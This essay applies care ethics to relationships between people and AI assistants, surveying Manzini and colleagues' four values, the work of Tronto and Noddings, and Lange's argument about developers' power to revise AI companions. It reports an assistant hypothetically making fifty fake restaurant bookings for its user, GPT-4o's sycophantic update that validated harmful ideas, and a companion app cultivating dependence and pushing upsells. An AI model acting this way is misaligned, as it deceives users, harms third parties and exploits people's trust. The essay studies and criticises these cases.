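# Care ethics and appropriate relationships between humans and AI assistants

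## What does care ethics say about good relationships?

Care ethics is a moral theory that feminist thinkers have developed since the 1980s. It starts from relationships, people's dependence on one another and the work of meeting needs, whereas older theories start from rules, rights or good consequences. Early work focused on the relationships between mothers and children, nurses and patients, and teachers and pupils. More recently, philosophers and AI companies have drawn on it to judge relationships between people and AI assistants.

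Suppose a retired man, living alone since his wife died, has used the same AI assistant every day for two years. It renews his prescriptions, pays his bills and deals with letters from the pension office. In the evenings he talks to it about his wife. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Iason Gabriel and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2024) calls this kind of software an advanced AI assistant, meaning an AI agent with a natural-language interface that plans and carries out actions for a user, across one or more domains, in line with the user's expectations.

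Checking the assistant's answers one at a time would not show what two years of conversations have done to the man, or what would happen to him if the relationship changed or ended. Every answer could be fine, and he may still have stopped ringing his daughter because the assistant is easier to talk to, and may no longer know how to pay a bill himself. Or he may see his daughter on Sundays because the assistant reminds him to. Gabriel and colleagues judge such relationships by benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care, and care needs the most explaining.

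### Gilligan and the Heinz dilemma

Care ethics began as a dispute within psychology. Lawrence Kohlberg measured moral development on a six-stage scale that ran from a child's egocentric idea of fairness, through the conventions of society, to free-standing principles of equality and reciprocity. He gave people moral dilemmas and scored their reasoning. In the best-known dilemma, a man named Heinz cannot afford the drug that would save his wife's life, and the druggist will not lower the price. Kohlberg asked whether Heinz should steal it.

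Gilligan (2005), in *Images of Relationship*, a reprint of the second chapter of her 1982 book *In a Different Voice*, compares how two eleven-year-olds from the same class answer the question of whether Heinz should steal a drug to save his wife's life. Jake says he should, because the druggist can make his thousand dollars later from other customers, but Heinz cannot get his wife back. Jake calls the dilemma "sort of like a math problem with humans" and expects a judge to reach the same solution. Amy says that Heinz shouldn't steal the drug, but that his wife shouldn't die either. If he steals it, he might go to jail, and then his wife might fall ill again with nobody to get her more. Amy suggests that he might borrow the money, and says he and the druggist should talk until they find another way. On Kohlberg's scale, Jake's answers score as a mix of stages three and four, and Amy's as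 a mix of stages two and three, a full stage less mature.

Gilligan argues that the interviewer was asking whether Heinz should act, while Amy assumed he must and was working out how. In Amy's view, the wrong is the druggist's failure to respond to a dying woman, and the remedy is to make him, or somebody else who can help, see her condition. The interviewer did not recognise this as an answer and kept repeating the question, and Amy grew less sure of herself.

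Two children prove nothing about boys and girls in general, and Gilligan writes that she chose Amy to raise a problem of interpretation, not to illustrate a sex difference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* cites critics who found the samples in her larger studies too small and too uniform. Amy also arguably escapes the dilemma by doubting its terms, since the druggist refuses in the story and she does not quite believe it. But the philosophical point holds even if Amy is wrong about the druggist. If a psychologist's scale gives high scores only for ranking rival claims, concern for how people will go on living with one another will always look immature, and nobody using the scale can find out whether that concern is worth anything.

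### The one-caring and the cared-for

Two years after Gilligan's book, the philosopher Nel Noddings described in *Caring* (1984) what happens between two people when one, the "one-caring", cares for the other, the "cared-for". Aiken's *Feminist Ethics* reprints part of *Caring*.

For Noddings, caring begins with engrossment, a kind of attention in which the one-caring stops analysing and planning for a while and takes in what the other person feels. She distinguishes this from putting oneself in another's shoes, which she regards as projection. She imagines having lunch with a colleague for whom she has little respect. During light talk, he describes an experience in the wartime navy and how it led him to become a teacher. She would have acted differently in his place, and her professional opinion of him doesn't change, but she can never again be wholly without regard for him.

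Noddings says that a motivational shift accompanies this attention. The one-caring puts her energy at the other's service and perhaps, "although not necessarily", at the service of his ends. That qualification means that caring for someone is different from doing whatever he asks. Caring can also include planning and problem-solving, but the danger is that the one-caring turns the person into a problem, never returns her attention to him, and ends up caring about the problem instead.

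The cared-for also contributes to a caring relation. *Degrees of Care* (Bennett, 2023) quotes Noddings's formula that W and X are in a caring relation if and only if W cares for X and X recognises that W cares for X. (Whether software could take W's place is a separate dispute.) X can show this recognition without giving thanks. A pupil may show it by throwing herself into a project, or an infant by a general glow of well-being. The response lets the one-caring know whether her efforts are working, and it sustains her, since parents and teachers who get no response at all wear out.

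The philosopher Eva Kittay holds that the response is a condition of care, not only a sign that care has gone well. She treats "care" as an achievement word, like "cure", so someone who lovingly waters a plant from a glass that turns out to hold vinegar has not, in the full sense, cared for it. Bennett replies that doctors can cure a comatose patient's pneumonia without the patient ever knowing, so the comparison with curing gives no reason to demand recognition. The condition is also hard for carers to check, because people often hide the failure of care out of kindness to them. Bennett prefers to treat care as a matter of degree. That seems the better reading, because it preserves Noddings's insight that nobody can judge a caring relationship from the carer's side alone, and it avoids the odd conclusion that a nurse at the bedside of an unconscious patient is not caring for him.

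### The phases of care

Noddings describes care between two people. Berenice Fisher and the political theorist Joan Tronto wanted a broader account. Their 1990 definition treats caring as an activity of the whole human species, covering all the work people put in to "maintain, continue, and repair our 'world'" and to live in it as well as they can. That world includes bodies, selves and the environment, so hospital laundry counts as care along with nursing.

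Critics have often called this definition too broad. Tronto (2008), in *Defining Care*, an excerpt from her 1993 book *Moral Boundaries*, distinguishes care from other activities by its purpose. Carers take another's needs as the starting point for what they do. Playing, making art and marketing a new product are therefore not care in themselves, though people can do them with a caring aim. The definition also covers bad care, so calling something care does not imply that it is good. Tronto (2013), in *Caring Democracy*, defends including bad care as an advantage and recalls Uma Narayan's observation that British colonialists in India justified their rule as care for the people they ruled.

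Tronto divides care into phases and matches each with a moral quality, in order to tell good care from bad. Suppose a home carer visits a woman with limited mobility every lunchtime. Before the visits began, somebody had to notice that the woman was not managing to eat at midday. This is "caring about", and it requires attentiveness, the ability to suspend one's own interests and see things from her position. Somebody then had to take responsibility for meeting the need, as an agency does when it finds the money, hires staff and draws up a rota. Tronto first called this phase "taking care of" and later "caring for". She includes giving money in it because someone still has to do the shopping and cooking before the woman can eat. Doing that work is "care-giving", which requires competence. Tronto counts competence as a moral requirement as well as a technical one, since even a kind carer fails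 the woman by serving food she cannot swallow. Finally, in "care-receiving", the woman responds to the care. The moral quality here is responsiveness, which means observing her response and using it to judge whether the care was good. If the receiver cannot respond, somebody else close to the situation may have to judge.

Tronto includes the last phase because carers get needs wrong. In her example, a volunteer brings a hot meal to a woman with limited mobility. The volunteer has another client waiting and would find it quicker to feed her, but the woman would rather feed herself. The volunteer is right that she is hungry and has brought the right food, but may still injure her dignity by feeding her. Tronto regards such conflicts as normal, and picturing care as harmony between two loving people would hide them.

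On this account, care goes well when its phases fit together, and they fit badly when different people handle them and never hear from one another. Tronto observes that those who pay for care often feel no duty to supervise it, while the person receiving it has no way to complain to them. She calls the advantage of not having to know about such problems "privileged irresponsibility".

In 2013 she added a fifth phase, "caring with", which requires that the ways of meeting needs be consistent with justice, equality and freedom for all. The matching qualities are plurality, communication, trust, respect and solidarity. For the woman and her carer, this phase covers things a single visit would not reveal, such as whether the woman has a say in how long the visits last and whether the carer earns enough to look after her own household.

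### Dependence, domination and autonomy

Kittay, who built her account of equality on the work of caring for seriously disabled people, rejects the view that someone like the woman is an exception to normal adult life. Held (2006), in *The Ethics of Care*, reports that Kittay thinks it an illusion that society consists of free, equal and independent individuals who can choose whether to associate. Everyone depends on others in childhood, most people do so again in illness or old age, and some do all their lives. Held adds that adults can act as if they were independent only because of a network of other people. Tronto suspects that people hold this illusion because they want to see themselves as not needy, and that they look down on those who need care for the same reason.

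If dependence is normal, it cannot by itself show that a relationship is bad. The relationship should be judged by how people use the power that others' dependence gives them. Held warns that benevolent concern can become "controlling domination". A carer who decides when the woman in their care gets up, whom she sees and what she spends may sincerely want the best for her and still dominate her.

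Exploitation is a different wrong, in which one side profits unfairly from the other's need or goodwill. A carer might, for example, talk a client into changing her will. Care ethicists have written more about the exploitation of carers. Diemut Bubeck, whose work Held discusses, argues that the sexual division of labour exploits women by extracting unpaid care from them. Tronto borrows Judith Hicks Stiehm's phrase "the protection racket" for a subtler pattern, in which protection reinforces the need for itself. Tronto has armies in mind, but a carer does the same on a small scale if she discourages a client from relearning to cook and so remains indispensable.

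This challenges the usual idea of autonomy as independence, which implies that every hour of help reduces the woman's autonomy. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar's collection *Relational Autonomy* (2000) sets out the view that social relationships can build up or undermine a person's capacity to govern their own life. Theories of relational autonomy differ. Some philosophers think it enough that a person reflects on her motives in the right way, while others also require something like self-respect. On any of these theories, hours of help are the wrong measure of her autonomy. A carer adds to it by taking the woman to a meeting she wants to attend and waiting while she makes up her mind about things, whereas a husband who gives her no practical help and mocks every decision she makes reduces it.

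Held describes the autonomy that care ethicists seek as a capacity to reshape relations and cultivate new ones, including by moving away from some people. We could therefore judge a relationship by whether it has left the person more or less able to change it. A close, lifelong dependence can pass this test. The test works worst for people with severe cognitive disabilities, who may never be able to reshape their relationships much and who are among the people Kittay most wants a moral theory to include.

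### Strangers and self-sacrifice

Noddings pictures each person at the centre of concentric circles, with loved ones innermost, then people they have some regard for, then people they have yet to meet. She originally held that the obligation to care is weaker towards distant people when there is no hope that they will complete the relation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics replied that this excuses comfortable people from thinking about global poverty and invites favouritism towards family and friends. Noddings later accepted a stronger obligation to care *about* distant people, but still denied that anyone can care *for* them all.

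Held answers by joining care to justice. She keeps the two values distinct and gives each priority in its own domain, justice in the law and care among family and friends, though neither is wholly absent from the other's domain. A parent who persistently favours one of two children, with no reason such as greater need, is not caring well, so good care within a family requires some fairness. Held also thinks care is the more fundamental value, because families have lasted for centuries with little justice, but without care no child would survive to have rights. This argument shows that justice depends on care, but not which should take priority when they conflict. The domains also overlap. A home carer, for example, works in someone's private house under a contract, often paid with public money. Held concedes that theorists are still working out how the two values fit together.

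Tronto does not use a division into domains. She argues that democratic politics should centre on allocating responsibilities for care, and that citizens are equal because they all receive care. A stranger therefore has a claim as a fellow citizen, whether or not anyone feels close to him. Her answer does not extend to people in other countries, because she leaves questions of international practice for another book.

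The other objection concerns the carer. Some early critics called care ethics a slave morality, Nietzsche's term for a moral outlook in which oppressed people turn their subservience into a virtue. If a society trains women to put others first, praising them for it helps keep them subservient. Noddings's theory is vulnerable to this objection because the "one-caring", her term for the carer, puts her own energy at another's disposal. Noddings sees some of the danger, remarking that when parents "live for" their children, both parents and children risk losing themselves.

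Held argues that excessive empathy can lead to a wrongful degree of self-denial, which is why people need an ethics of care and not just care. She adds that anyone who praises caring without asking who bears its burdens contributes to the exploitation of those who do. Tronto makes the same point with her idea of "passes", by which society excuses some people from caring because they earn money or provide protection, and leaves the work to the rest. As a remedy, Kittay proposes publicly provided, paid workers to care for the carers.

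These replies succeed, but they rely on a standard of equality that Noddings's relation between one-caring and cared-for does not supply. Bubeck would deny that this standard comes from outside care. She argues that considerations of justice arise within care itself, because a carer with limited time has to decide how to divide it among several people in need. Her argument establishes fairness among those who receive care, but not fairness towards the carer. Held, Tronto and Kittay add this by treating the carer as someone with needs and claims of her own.

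## What makes a relationship with an AI assistant appropriate?

In 2024 Arianna Manzini and five colleagues, most of them at Google, applied care ethics and three other moral ideas to the relationships people form with AI assistants. Their work first appeared as Chapter 11 of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, and *The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) is a revised version for a conference on AI ethics. They consider any assistant that can hold a conversation, including one sold for tutoring or office work, because people can grow attached to those too. They count the company as a third party in every such relationship because it builds the assistant and can change it.

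### A minimal standard

Calling a relationship between a person and an AI assistant "appropriate" can mean that it measures up to an ideal of a good relationship, or only that it breaks none of a short list of moral requirements. Manzini and colleagues choose the second, minimal meaning because users can reasonably disagree about what they want. One person may want a brisk secretary and another may want company in the evenings, and a developer that built a single ideal into its product would overrule one of them. Manzini and colleagues leave open whether anybody should encourage relationships that meet these requirements.

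The philosopher Shannon Vallor told Hendrix (2024), in *Considering the Ethics of AI Assistants*, that "appropriate" is only a placeholder. A relationship can be good for someone in one way and bad in another, so anyone using the term needs to specify those ways.

The minimal standard has a cost. If the list leaves out a requirement, a relationship can satisfy everything on it and still be wrong.

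### Four values and four risks

Manzini and colleagues base their list on values they find in appropriate relationships between people. The simplest is benefit. A friend who offers shelter to someone in need helps them stay healthy and safe, and a deep friendship is also worth having for its own sake. A relationship need not always produce benefits, but if it never does, or if its burdens consistently outweigh its benefits, there is a presumption against it.

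Flourishing comes from virtue ethics, the tradition concerned with the character people develop. The paper uses it to mean room for personal growth, so that people can become who they want to be and live well with others. It concedes that benefit and flourishing may both reduce to wellbeing, but separates them because someone thinking about benefit tends to look at separate, short-term effects rather than at a life as a whole. The retired man who talks to his assistant about his late wife may benefit from every conversation and still flourish less if the conversations have replaced his calls to his daughter.

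Autonomy means governing oneself and acting on one's own motives. One test for it comes from medical ethics, where a patient's consent is valid only if the patient has the capacity to decide, is not under anyone else's control, and knows the relevant facts.

For care, they cite Fisher and Tronto's definition and treat the commitment to meet one another's needs as central. They note that carers can abuse their power, and so ask them for the qualities Tronto describes and for knowledge of the particular person and situation. This is partly why they let the weight of each value vary with context. For example, we expect confidentiality from a therapist but hardly think about it with a shopkeeper.

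Four features of assistants put these values at risk:

- **Human-like cues over long use.** Assistants talk like people and can remember earlier conversations for months or years. Repeated contact over time is usually how people come to trust one another.
- **Agency.** They can carry out a chain of actions with little supervision, so a user may hand over decisions along with chores.
- **Generality.** A teenager who is learning to code from an AI tutor may start confiding in it, and it is then unclear whether the norms for tutors or for counsellors apply.
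- **Depth of dependence.** If one assistant handles most of a person's daily tasks, a single failure can disrupt all of them at once.

The authors match each value with a risk and a set of recommendations.

| Value | Risk | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | The assistant directly harms the user, emotionally or physically | Test for toxic output and bad advice before release; study how readily users follow advice; monitor effects afterwards |
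| Flourishing | The relationship limits the user's personal growth | Research how far to personalise, whether to limit time spent, and whether to serve short-term wants or long-term interests |
| Autonomy | The assistant or its developer exploits the user's emotional dependence | Do not design for emotional dependence; test for it and reduce it; give users a meaningful say without overtaxing them |
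| Care | The user depends on the assistant materially, without an adequate commitment from the developer | Reduce the harm if the service ends; involve users in design; work with experts |

Direct harm is the easiest of these to recognise. In 2023 a New Zealand supermarket's AI meal planner gave customers a recipe that would have produced chlorine gas.

Emotional dependence is harder to judge, because attachment can be innocent, like a child's love of a toy. It becomes dependence when the user finds it emotionally hard or impossible to give the assistant up. Manzini and colleagues worry mainly that others could exploit this dependence. A user who cannot bear to lose an assistant may hand over private data or believe things they would otherwise have questioned. People also restrain one another through disappointment, anger and loss of trust, but these don't affect software. Manzini and colleagues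 suggest borrowing from therapists' professional norms, which combine friendliness with emotional distance.

Some of the paper's recommendations are firmer than others. It says developers should not set out to make users dependent, for instance by having an assistant say that it missed them. On flourishing, it offers only research questions.

### Frictionless relationships

The reason for this caution is what many users want. One user of Replika, a companion app, said it appealed to her because "people come with baggage, attitude, ego", whereas with the app she was in control. Manzini and colleagues use Vallor's term "frictionless" for relationships like this, in which nobody else's opinions and preferences get in the way. A developer that wants people to keep using its product has a commercial reason to offer such relationships. They can also arise by accident through sycophancy, the tendency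 of language models to give the answer a user prefers.

The authors see two dangers. People who meet only agreement have little reason to examine their own mistakes, and people who get used to an assistant that never resists them may come to expect the same from other people, or may withdraw from them. Later studies have begun to test both of these predictions about behaviour. The authors fear that developers will build only products that please people in the moment, so that those who want help with growing will find none. They do not say that everyone should use an assistant for self-improvement, a demand that would be hard to defend even between friends.

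This stems from a gap between two kinds of preference. Revealed preferences are those people show through their choices, such as what they click on or which of two answers they rate higher when a company trains a model. Ideal preferences are what they would want if they were fully informed and had time to think clearly. The retired man reveals a preference for the assistant by using it every evening, but on reflection he might have preferred it to suggest ringing his daughter.

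But nobody can observe ideal preferences directly, and a developer that claims to serve them may impose its own idea of a good life. Manzini and colleagues reject that as paternalism. They want assistants to help when users ask and in the way users expect, which is hard to reconcile with wanting assistants to challenge users. A partial solution is to let users decide in advance how much the assistant should challenge them. On a good day, the man could tell the assistant to nag him about his daughter on bad days. This respects his judgement and fits a minimal standard, though it does least for people who are too isolated, or too content, ever to ask.

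### The navigation case

To explain material dependence, Manzini and colleagues describe a visually impaired person who could register for a healthcare programme that helps people find their way around cities. The person decides not to, because an AI assistant already does this and they assume it will continue to. The paper uses the case to illustrate care, but the other three values also apply.

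Suppose the user is a woman who travels to work. The assistant benefits her if it gets her there safely, and at hours when no human guide would be available. It harms her if it misjudges a crossing. The recommendation to study how readily users follow advice matters a great deal here, because in experiments cited in the paper, people followed a robot's directions in an emergency after watching it navigate badly.

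Whether she flourishes depends on what she does with the help. She may explore parts of the city she used to avoid, or she may lose skills that the programme would have kept up and be unable to manage a route on her own. If she does not want to practise those skills, the paper's standard does not require her to.

She has the capacity to decide and nobody forced her, but her autonomy also depends on what she knew. She turned the programme down because she believed the assistant would keep working. If the company never told her that it might withdraw the feature, she was missing the most important fact. Agreeing to terms and conditions on the first day would not solve this, since many people accept them unread and few can foresee every later use. She may also become less free to refuse over time. If the company doubles its price two years later, when the programme has no places left, she can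 hardly say no.

Even if all of this goes well, the relationship can still fail by the standard of care. The assistant may be accurate, she may be thriving, and the company may have warned her honestly that the service could end. If it then ends, she cannot get to work, and the warning does not meet that need. This is the best argument for listing care separately, because the relationship can satisfy the other three values until the day the company switches the service off.

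### Care as a duty of developers

Manzini and colleagues address their recommendations about care to developers rather than to assistants. They doubt that an assistant can truly care, if caring involves feeling concern. But a developer can make decisions that change a user's life, with little risk that the user will affect it as much in return. In 2023, for example, Replika's developer removed features that its users valued.

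The recommendations closely follow Tronto's four qualities. Developers should take responsibility for meeting users' needs, at least by reducing the harm if a service has to close. They can show attentiveness and responsiveness by involving users in design. They should be competent to meet the needs they take on, for example by working with experts, and should otherwise stay out of areas such as mental health. The paper compares these duties with those of doctors and therapists. It argues that the moral reasons behind those professions' rules plausibly apply to developers once people rely on an assistant for essential needs, though it does not claim that the rules themselves do.

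A single recommendation about participatory design covers both attentiveness and responsiveness, but for Tronto, responsiveness comes after the care-giving. Combining the two makes it easy for a company to consult users before launch and then stop listening. The woman who relies on navigation also needs a way to complain in the second year.

The paper also makes little use of relational autonomy, which appears only in a footnote on the history of shared decision-making between doctors and patients. The main text defines autonomy through consent, which suits a single decision such as an operation better than a relationship, where each step can be voluntary and informed while the person slowly loses the ability to leave. A relational test would assess whether two years with the assistant have left the woman more or less able to run her life, including her ability to change how she gets around.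 That would connect emotional and material dependence, which the paper places under separate values.

### Limits the authors admit

All six authors work in Europe or the United States, and they acknowledge that their sources are Western and may not represent how other cultures understand appropriateness. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) describes some of what this leaves out. In Ubuntu philosophy, networks of relationships make someone a person, which raises the question of whether an AI can take part in them. Some people in Japan hold funerals for robotic companions. A Confucian might advise caution about entering relationships with AI, because software lacks the felt emotion that Confucians consider essential.

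Manzini and colleagues can answer part of this by adapting each value to local understandings. They note that medical researchers working across continents have already adapted their consent procedures, in some places by seeking a community's agreement. This answer will not satisfy someone who thinks a list of values for judging individual relationships is the wrong place to begin.

They also rely on an analogy with human relationships, although they assume that an assistant has no experiences and so cannot benefit or flourish. They defend the analogy by arguing that some valuable human relationships, such as a parent's with a child, are not fully reciprocal either, and that some of the risks arise from the differences between people and assistants. But they grant that a person may choose an assistant because it is not human and offers something that people do not. The analogy is safest in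 the recommendations about care, which concern the relationship between users and the people who run a company.

Effects on third parties are a more serious gap. In her interview with Hendrix, Vallor imagines asking an assistant to book a quiet restaurant for an anniversary. The assistant reserves a table, then makes fifty fake bookings to keep the room empty. The couple get the evening they wanted, and if we consider only them, none of the four values gives a reason to object. Manzini and colleagues accept that harm to others can make a relationship inappropriate, and mention a user who neglects dependent relatives, but they do not develop the point.

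Adding a requirement not to wrong other people would resolve the restaurant case. It would not resolve the case of the retired man's daughter, who loses something when he stops calling her but has no clear right to his calls.

### Respect within the interaction

Two of the six authors, Lize Alberts and Geoff Keeling, also helped develop an approach that looks more closely at how an assistant treats someone from one exchange to the next. *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?* (Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery, 2024) starts from the finding that people apply social norms to machines even when they know the machines intend nothing. Shoppers, for example, have felt insulted by self-checkout tills. Developers usually aim for answers that are helpful, honest and harmless, but a sentence with no offensive words can still be hurtful in context. One of the paper's examples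 is an app that congratulates a user on having taken no steps that day. Small slights can also add up, especially when the user has already corrected the assistant.

Their standard is respect, meaning behaviour that gives proper weight to the fact that someone is a person, as distinct from admiration for a person's merits. They derive three duties from it: to affirm the user's sense of autonomy, competence and self-worth. They support these with psychological research on what people need in order to do well. In practice, an assistant should not act for users without permission, give extra help before they ask, or apologise unless it can change its behaviour. They connect this to care ethics through person-centred care, an approach in medicine that treats patients as individuals and not as diagnoses.

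The navigation case shows what respect adds. Alberts and colleagues cite a common complaint from disabled adults that others speak to them in a baby voice or rush to help without asking. An assistant could guide the woman safely for years, with a firm commitment from its developer, and still talk to her like a child. Manzini and colleagues could fairly reply that benefit already rules out emotional harm and that an attentive developer would notice the tone, but they would have to widen their recommendations on direct harm, which concentrate on toxic content and bad advice.

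Respect cannot replace the four values, though. Alberts and colleagues give great weight to how users feel they are treated, but a flattering assistant can make someone feel capable and valued while their dependence grows. Forbidding manipulation, as they do, helps in the worst cases. But they also recommend that assistants remember users' insecurities and traumas to avoid hurting them, and this kind of memory is part of what draws people into attachment. The woman also cannot tell from a conversation, however respectful, whether the service will exist next year.

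### Norms that vary by role

Earp and colleagues think we cannot judge an assistant's behaviour until we know what role it fills. In their example, a user tells a chatbot that they feel lonely and depressed and have nobody to talk to. The chatbot replies that it has to change the topic and suggests looking for other resources. This reply looks like a fault if the chatbot belongs to a wellness app and screens people for mental health problems, but it may be a sensible limit if the chatbot is a maths tutor.

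*The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* (Reinecke, Earp and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that describes relationships by four functions. Care means helping someone in need without expecting a return, and transaction means a balanced exchange. Hierarchy coordinates people who have unequal authority, and mating covers sexual and romantic bonds. How strongly people expect or forbid each function depends on the type of relationship. The paper reports that Americans expect strong care between siblings, little transaction or hierarchy, and no mating. Profiles like this predicted people's moral judgements better than genetic relatedness or social closeness did. The paper adds that what a general principle requires depends on the AI's role, so respecting privacy may require different things of an AI therapist and an AI work assistant.

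This fills a gap in the work of Manzini and colleagues, who often say that appropriateness depends on context but give no method for working out what a given context requires.

They have two good replies. First, assistants rarely stay in one role, as the teenager with the coding tutor shows, and a developer could call its product a productivity tool to avoid the duties that come with friendship. A standard that holds across roles is harder to evade. Second, Earp and colleagues stress that their model describes what people expect and does not show that those expectations are right. They point out that the norm between doctors and patients has moved from "doctor knows best" towards shared decisions. Under the earlier norm, anyone who judged by role alone would have approved of the paternalism, and critics needed an independent value such as autonomy to object to it.

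The two approaches therefore work best together. The four values set minimum requirements, and the assistant's role determines what more to expect. A maths tutor does not have to become a lonely user's counsellor, but the value of benefit plausibly requires it to name somewhere the user can get help, instead of recommending "other resources" and going back to algebra.

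## Can an AI assistant care for its user, and who is responsible if it cannot?

Care ethicists disagree about what caring is, so they also disagree about whether an AI assistant could do it. Noddings thinks caring has to begin with feeling, and Manzini and colleagues are inclined to agree. On that view, software that feels nothing can only imitate care. Tronto thinks care is the work of meeting needs. On her view, an assistant that notices the retired man's tablets are running out and orders more has done some of that work.

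The assistant has not done all the work of care, because Tronto also requires someone to take responsibility for the need. If the order goes missing and the man spends a week without his tablets, he gains nothing by blaming the assistant. It cannot compensate him, lose its job or feel ashamed, so a person or a company has to answer for what happened.

In *Missing the human in AI*, Monti, Grünloh and Worthington (2026) argue that simulated care can also harm the person who receives it. In September 2023 the three researchers, who approached the subject from human-computer interaction, philosophy and law, each opened a free Replika account and kept a journal of using it for about two weeks. Replika's website advertised "the AI companion who cares". When one researcher mentioned stress at work and a bad night's sleep, the chatbot suggested a TV marathon. Another chose to receive a friendly selfie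 and got a blurred "romantic" one, with a prompt to pay for the premium version. Even so, this researcher came to feel sorry for the chatbot, bought it some jeans, and once stayed online for half an hour after hearing that dinner was ready.

The TV marathon is a failure of attentiveness by Tronto's standards, and a newer model might well avoid it. Monti and colleagues think a deeper problem would remain. They hold that care responds to a vulnerability all people share, and that human dignity depends on relationships with others who share it. A companion app invites its users to confide their needs to something that has no needs of its own, which they think treats the users as less than human.

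That argument would also apply to diaries, yet people pour out their needs to them without any loss of dignity. Monti and colleagues have a stronger objection to the app's promise to care, since no diary comes with one. Their evidence is slight, because it comes from three academics who were not looking for a companion and who tried a version that is now three years old. Monti and colleagues accept that such apps may comfort some lonely people and build their confidence. They prefer software that brings other people in, such as Wysa, a mental health chatbot that offers access to human therapists. By that standard, the retired man's assistant does better when it reminds him to see his daughter than when it keeps him talking all evening.

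If assistants can have experiences, one of them might really care for its user, and the user might owe it decent treatment in return. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, considers the issue "live enough to warrant caution", The Decoder reports. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, thinks AIs do not suffer. He calls protecting their welfare "very dangerous" because he believes models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control.

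### Who controls the relationship?

The developer's responsibility can be assessed without first settling whether the AI experiences anything. In *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, Lange (2026) focuses on who controls the relationship rather than on what the AI is or feels. Friends expect one another to show commitment, confide and make up after quarrels. Lange argues that these expectations presuppose three conditions, which he calls independence, non-control and non-substitutability.

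Independence means that what each friend contributes comes from that friend and not from an outsider's specifications. Upbringing and culture shape everyone, but the resulting character is the person's own and holds up under pressure. A companion app does not meet this condition because its developer sets its tone and limits, and its responses vary only within them.

Non-control means that no outsider can decide at will how either friend behaves. A developer can rewrite an AI companion's personality through training, hidden instructions and memory settings. An employer has no such power over an employee, even if it can make her wear a uniform.

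Non-substitutability means that no outsider can replace either friend while the relationship formally carries on. But a developer can put a different model behind the same name and chat history. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

A developer in this position has what Lange calls "unilateral relationship revision power". It can change how the AI treats its user, and the user cannot hold the developer answerable within the relationship. Lange compares this to Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano hides beneath a balcony and feeds Christian the words that win Roxane. She cannot hold Christian to words that were not his, and what she says to him does not reach Cyrano. If Roxane learned the truth, she could go to Cyrano, but Lange would say that she had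 no relationship with him to appeal to, just as a user who writes to the company is only a customer.

Lange objects to combining the power with a product that invites people to expect commitment, not to the power itself. Novelists have that power over their characters, and readers who grieve for a character have no complaint. He argues that a financial adviser who spends months winning a client's trust cannot later say that he promised nothing, and that if the adviser was following his firm's playbook, the firm has obligations too. Even if the firm compensates its clients fairly, warns them of changes and honours every contract, Lange thinks it does wrong by encouraging deep personal reliance on advisers whom it can reassign whenever it likes, because it leads clients to expect a continuity that it cannot guarantee.

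That last claim is the most doubtful, since a client given fair warning and compensation might feel disappointed but have no grievance. But Lange needs it, because otherwise a developer could keep the power and settle the matter with good terms of service. He holds only that the wrong is "pro tanto", meaning that there is a weighty reason against the design, which stronger reasons could outweigh. Relief for very lonely people might be such a reason, though he thinks a company that profits from the arrangement has a weaker excuse.

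### The Replika update

In February 2023 Replika's developer, Luka, removed sexual role-play from the app. That same month, Italy's data protection authority banned Replika, partly because the app did not check users' ages and minors might see sexual content. Users found that companions they had talked to for months or years had become "cold" and "distant". In March, Luka let people who had signed up before February switch back to an earlier version, as Monti and colleagues recount.

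Suppose one of these users had told her Replika about her divorce, and it had asked how she was every evening until the update. She took this as commitment. When the questions stopped, the app had not broken a promise, because it could not make one, and Luka had never been part of the conversation. Lange calls this "normative hollowing".

She had also made herself vulnerable. A friend who knew about the divorce would probably have confided something in return, and would have had to face her after betraying a secret. Luka could change the rules governing her disclosures without facing her. Lange calls this "displaced vulnerability". Doctors and lawyers also hold power over vulnerable people, but their clients are usually vulnerable already, whereas the developer of a companion app helps to create the vulnerability. Lange argues that this strengthens the developer's duties of loyalty and care.

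She also cannot make peace afterwards, a problem Lange calls "structural irreconcilability". The Replika she might forgive did not decide on the update, and Luka can apologise to her only as a customer. Even the restoration in March was another product decision that Luka could reverse.

Lange also discusses OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. The update made ChatGPT flatter its users and validate harmful ideas. OpenAI admitted that the model had become "too sycophantic" and withdrew the update within days, this time using the same power to revise its assistant to protect people. A developer without that power could not respond when its assistant harmed someone, so it could not meet Tronto's standard of responsiveness. Developers must therefore be able to revise their assistants, though they should have to answer for the revisions they make. The Italian authority's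 concern about minors also supports this conclusion.

### Nannies and informed users

Earp and colleagues compare relationships with AI to "layered" human ones, such as a child's relationship with a nanny whom the parents hire, instruct and can dismiss. Lange replies that the parents control the nanny's duties but not her character. They can ask her to be gentler at mealtimes, but if they dislike her temperament they have to hire somebody else. The reply works, though Lange does not mention that parents who dismiss a nanny also have to face their child, while a developer can change an AI companion without ever facing the user.

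Another objection is that users know they are talking to software, so they should not expect commitment from it. Lange answers that a product with a long memory and a warm, personal manner creates that expectation even in users who know it is software, and that developers design it to do so. Similarly, a disclaimer in the adviser's contract would not cancel the expectation created by months of his conduct.

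This explains why well-informed people form such expectations. Monti and colleagues knew what Replika was, and one of them still bought it jeans. But the explanation does not show that the expectations are reasonable, which Lange's argument requires. A filmgoer who cries over a character has not been wronged by anyone. The expectations are reasonable when the company itself promises what the user expects. Replika's website also described the app as "always here to listen and talk", and a user who believed this was relying on the company's own description. Lange's argument is therefore strongest against products that companies sell as companions.

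He makes a weaker claim about general-purpose assistants like the retired man's. A developer that can foresee people using its assistant as a companion must either design the assistant to discourage that use or accept the obligations that come with allowing it.

### What Lange asks of developers

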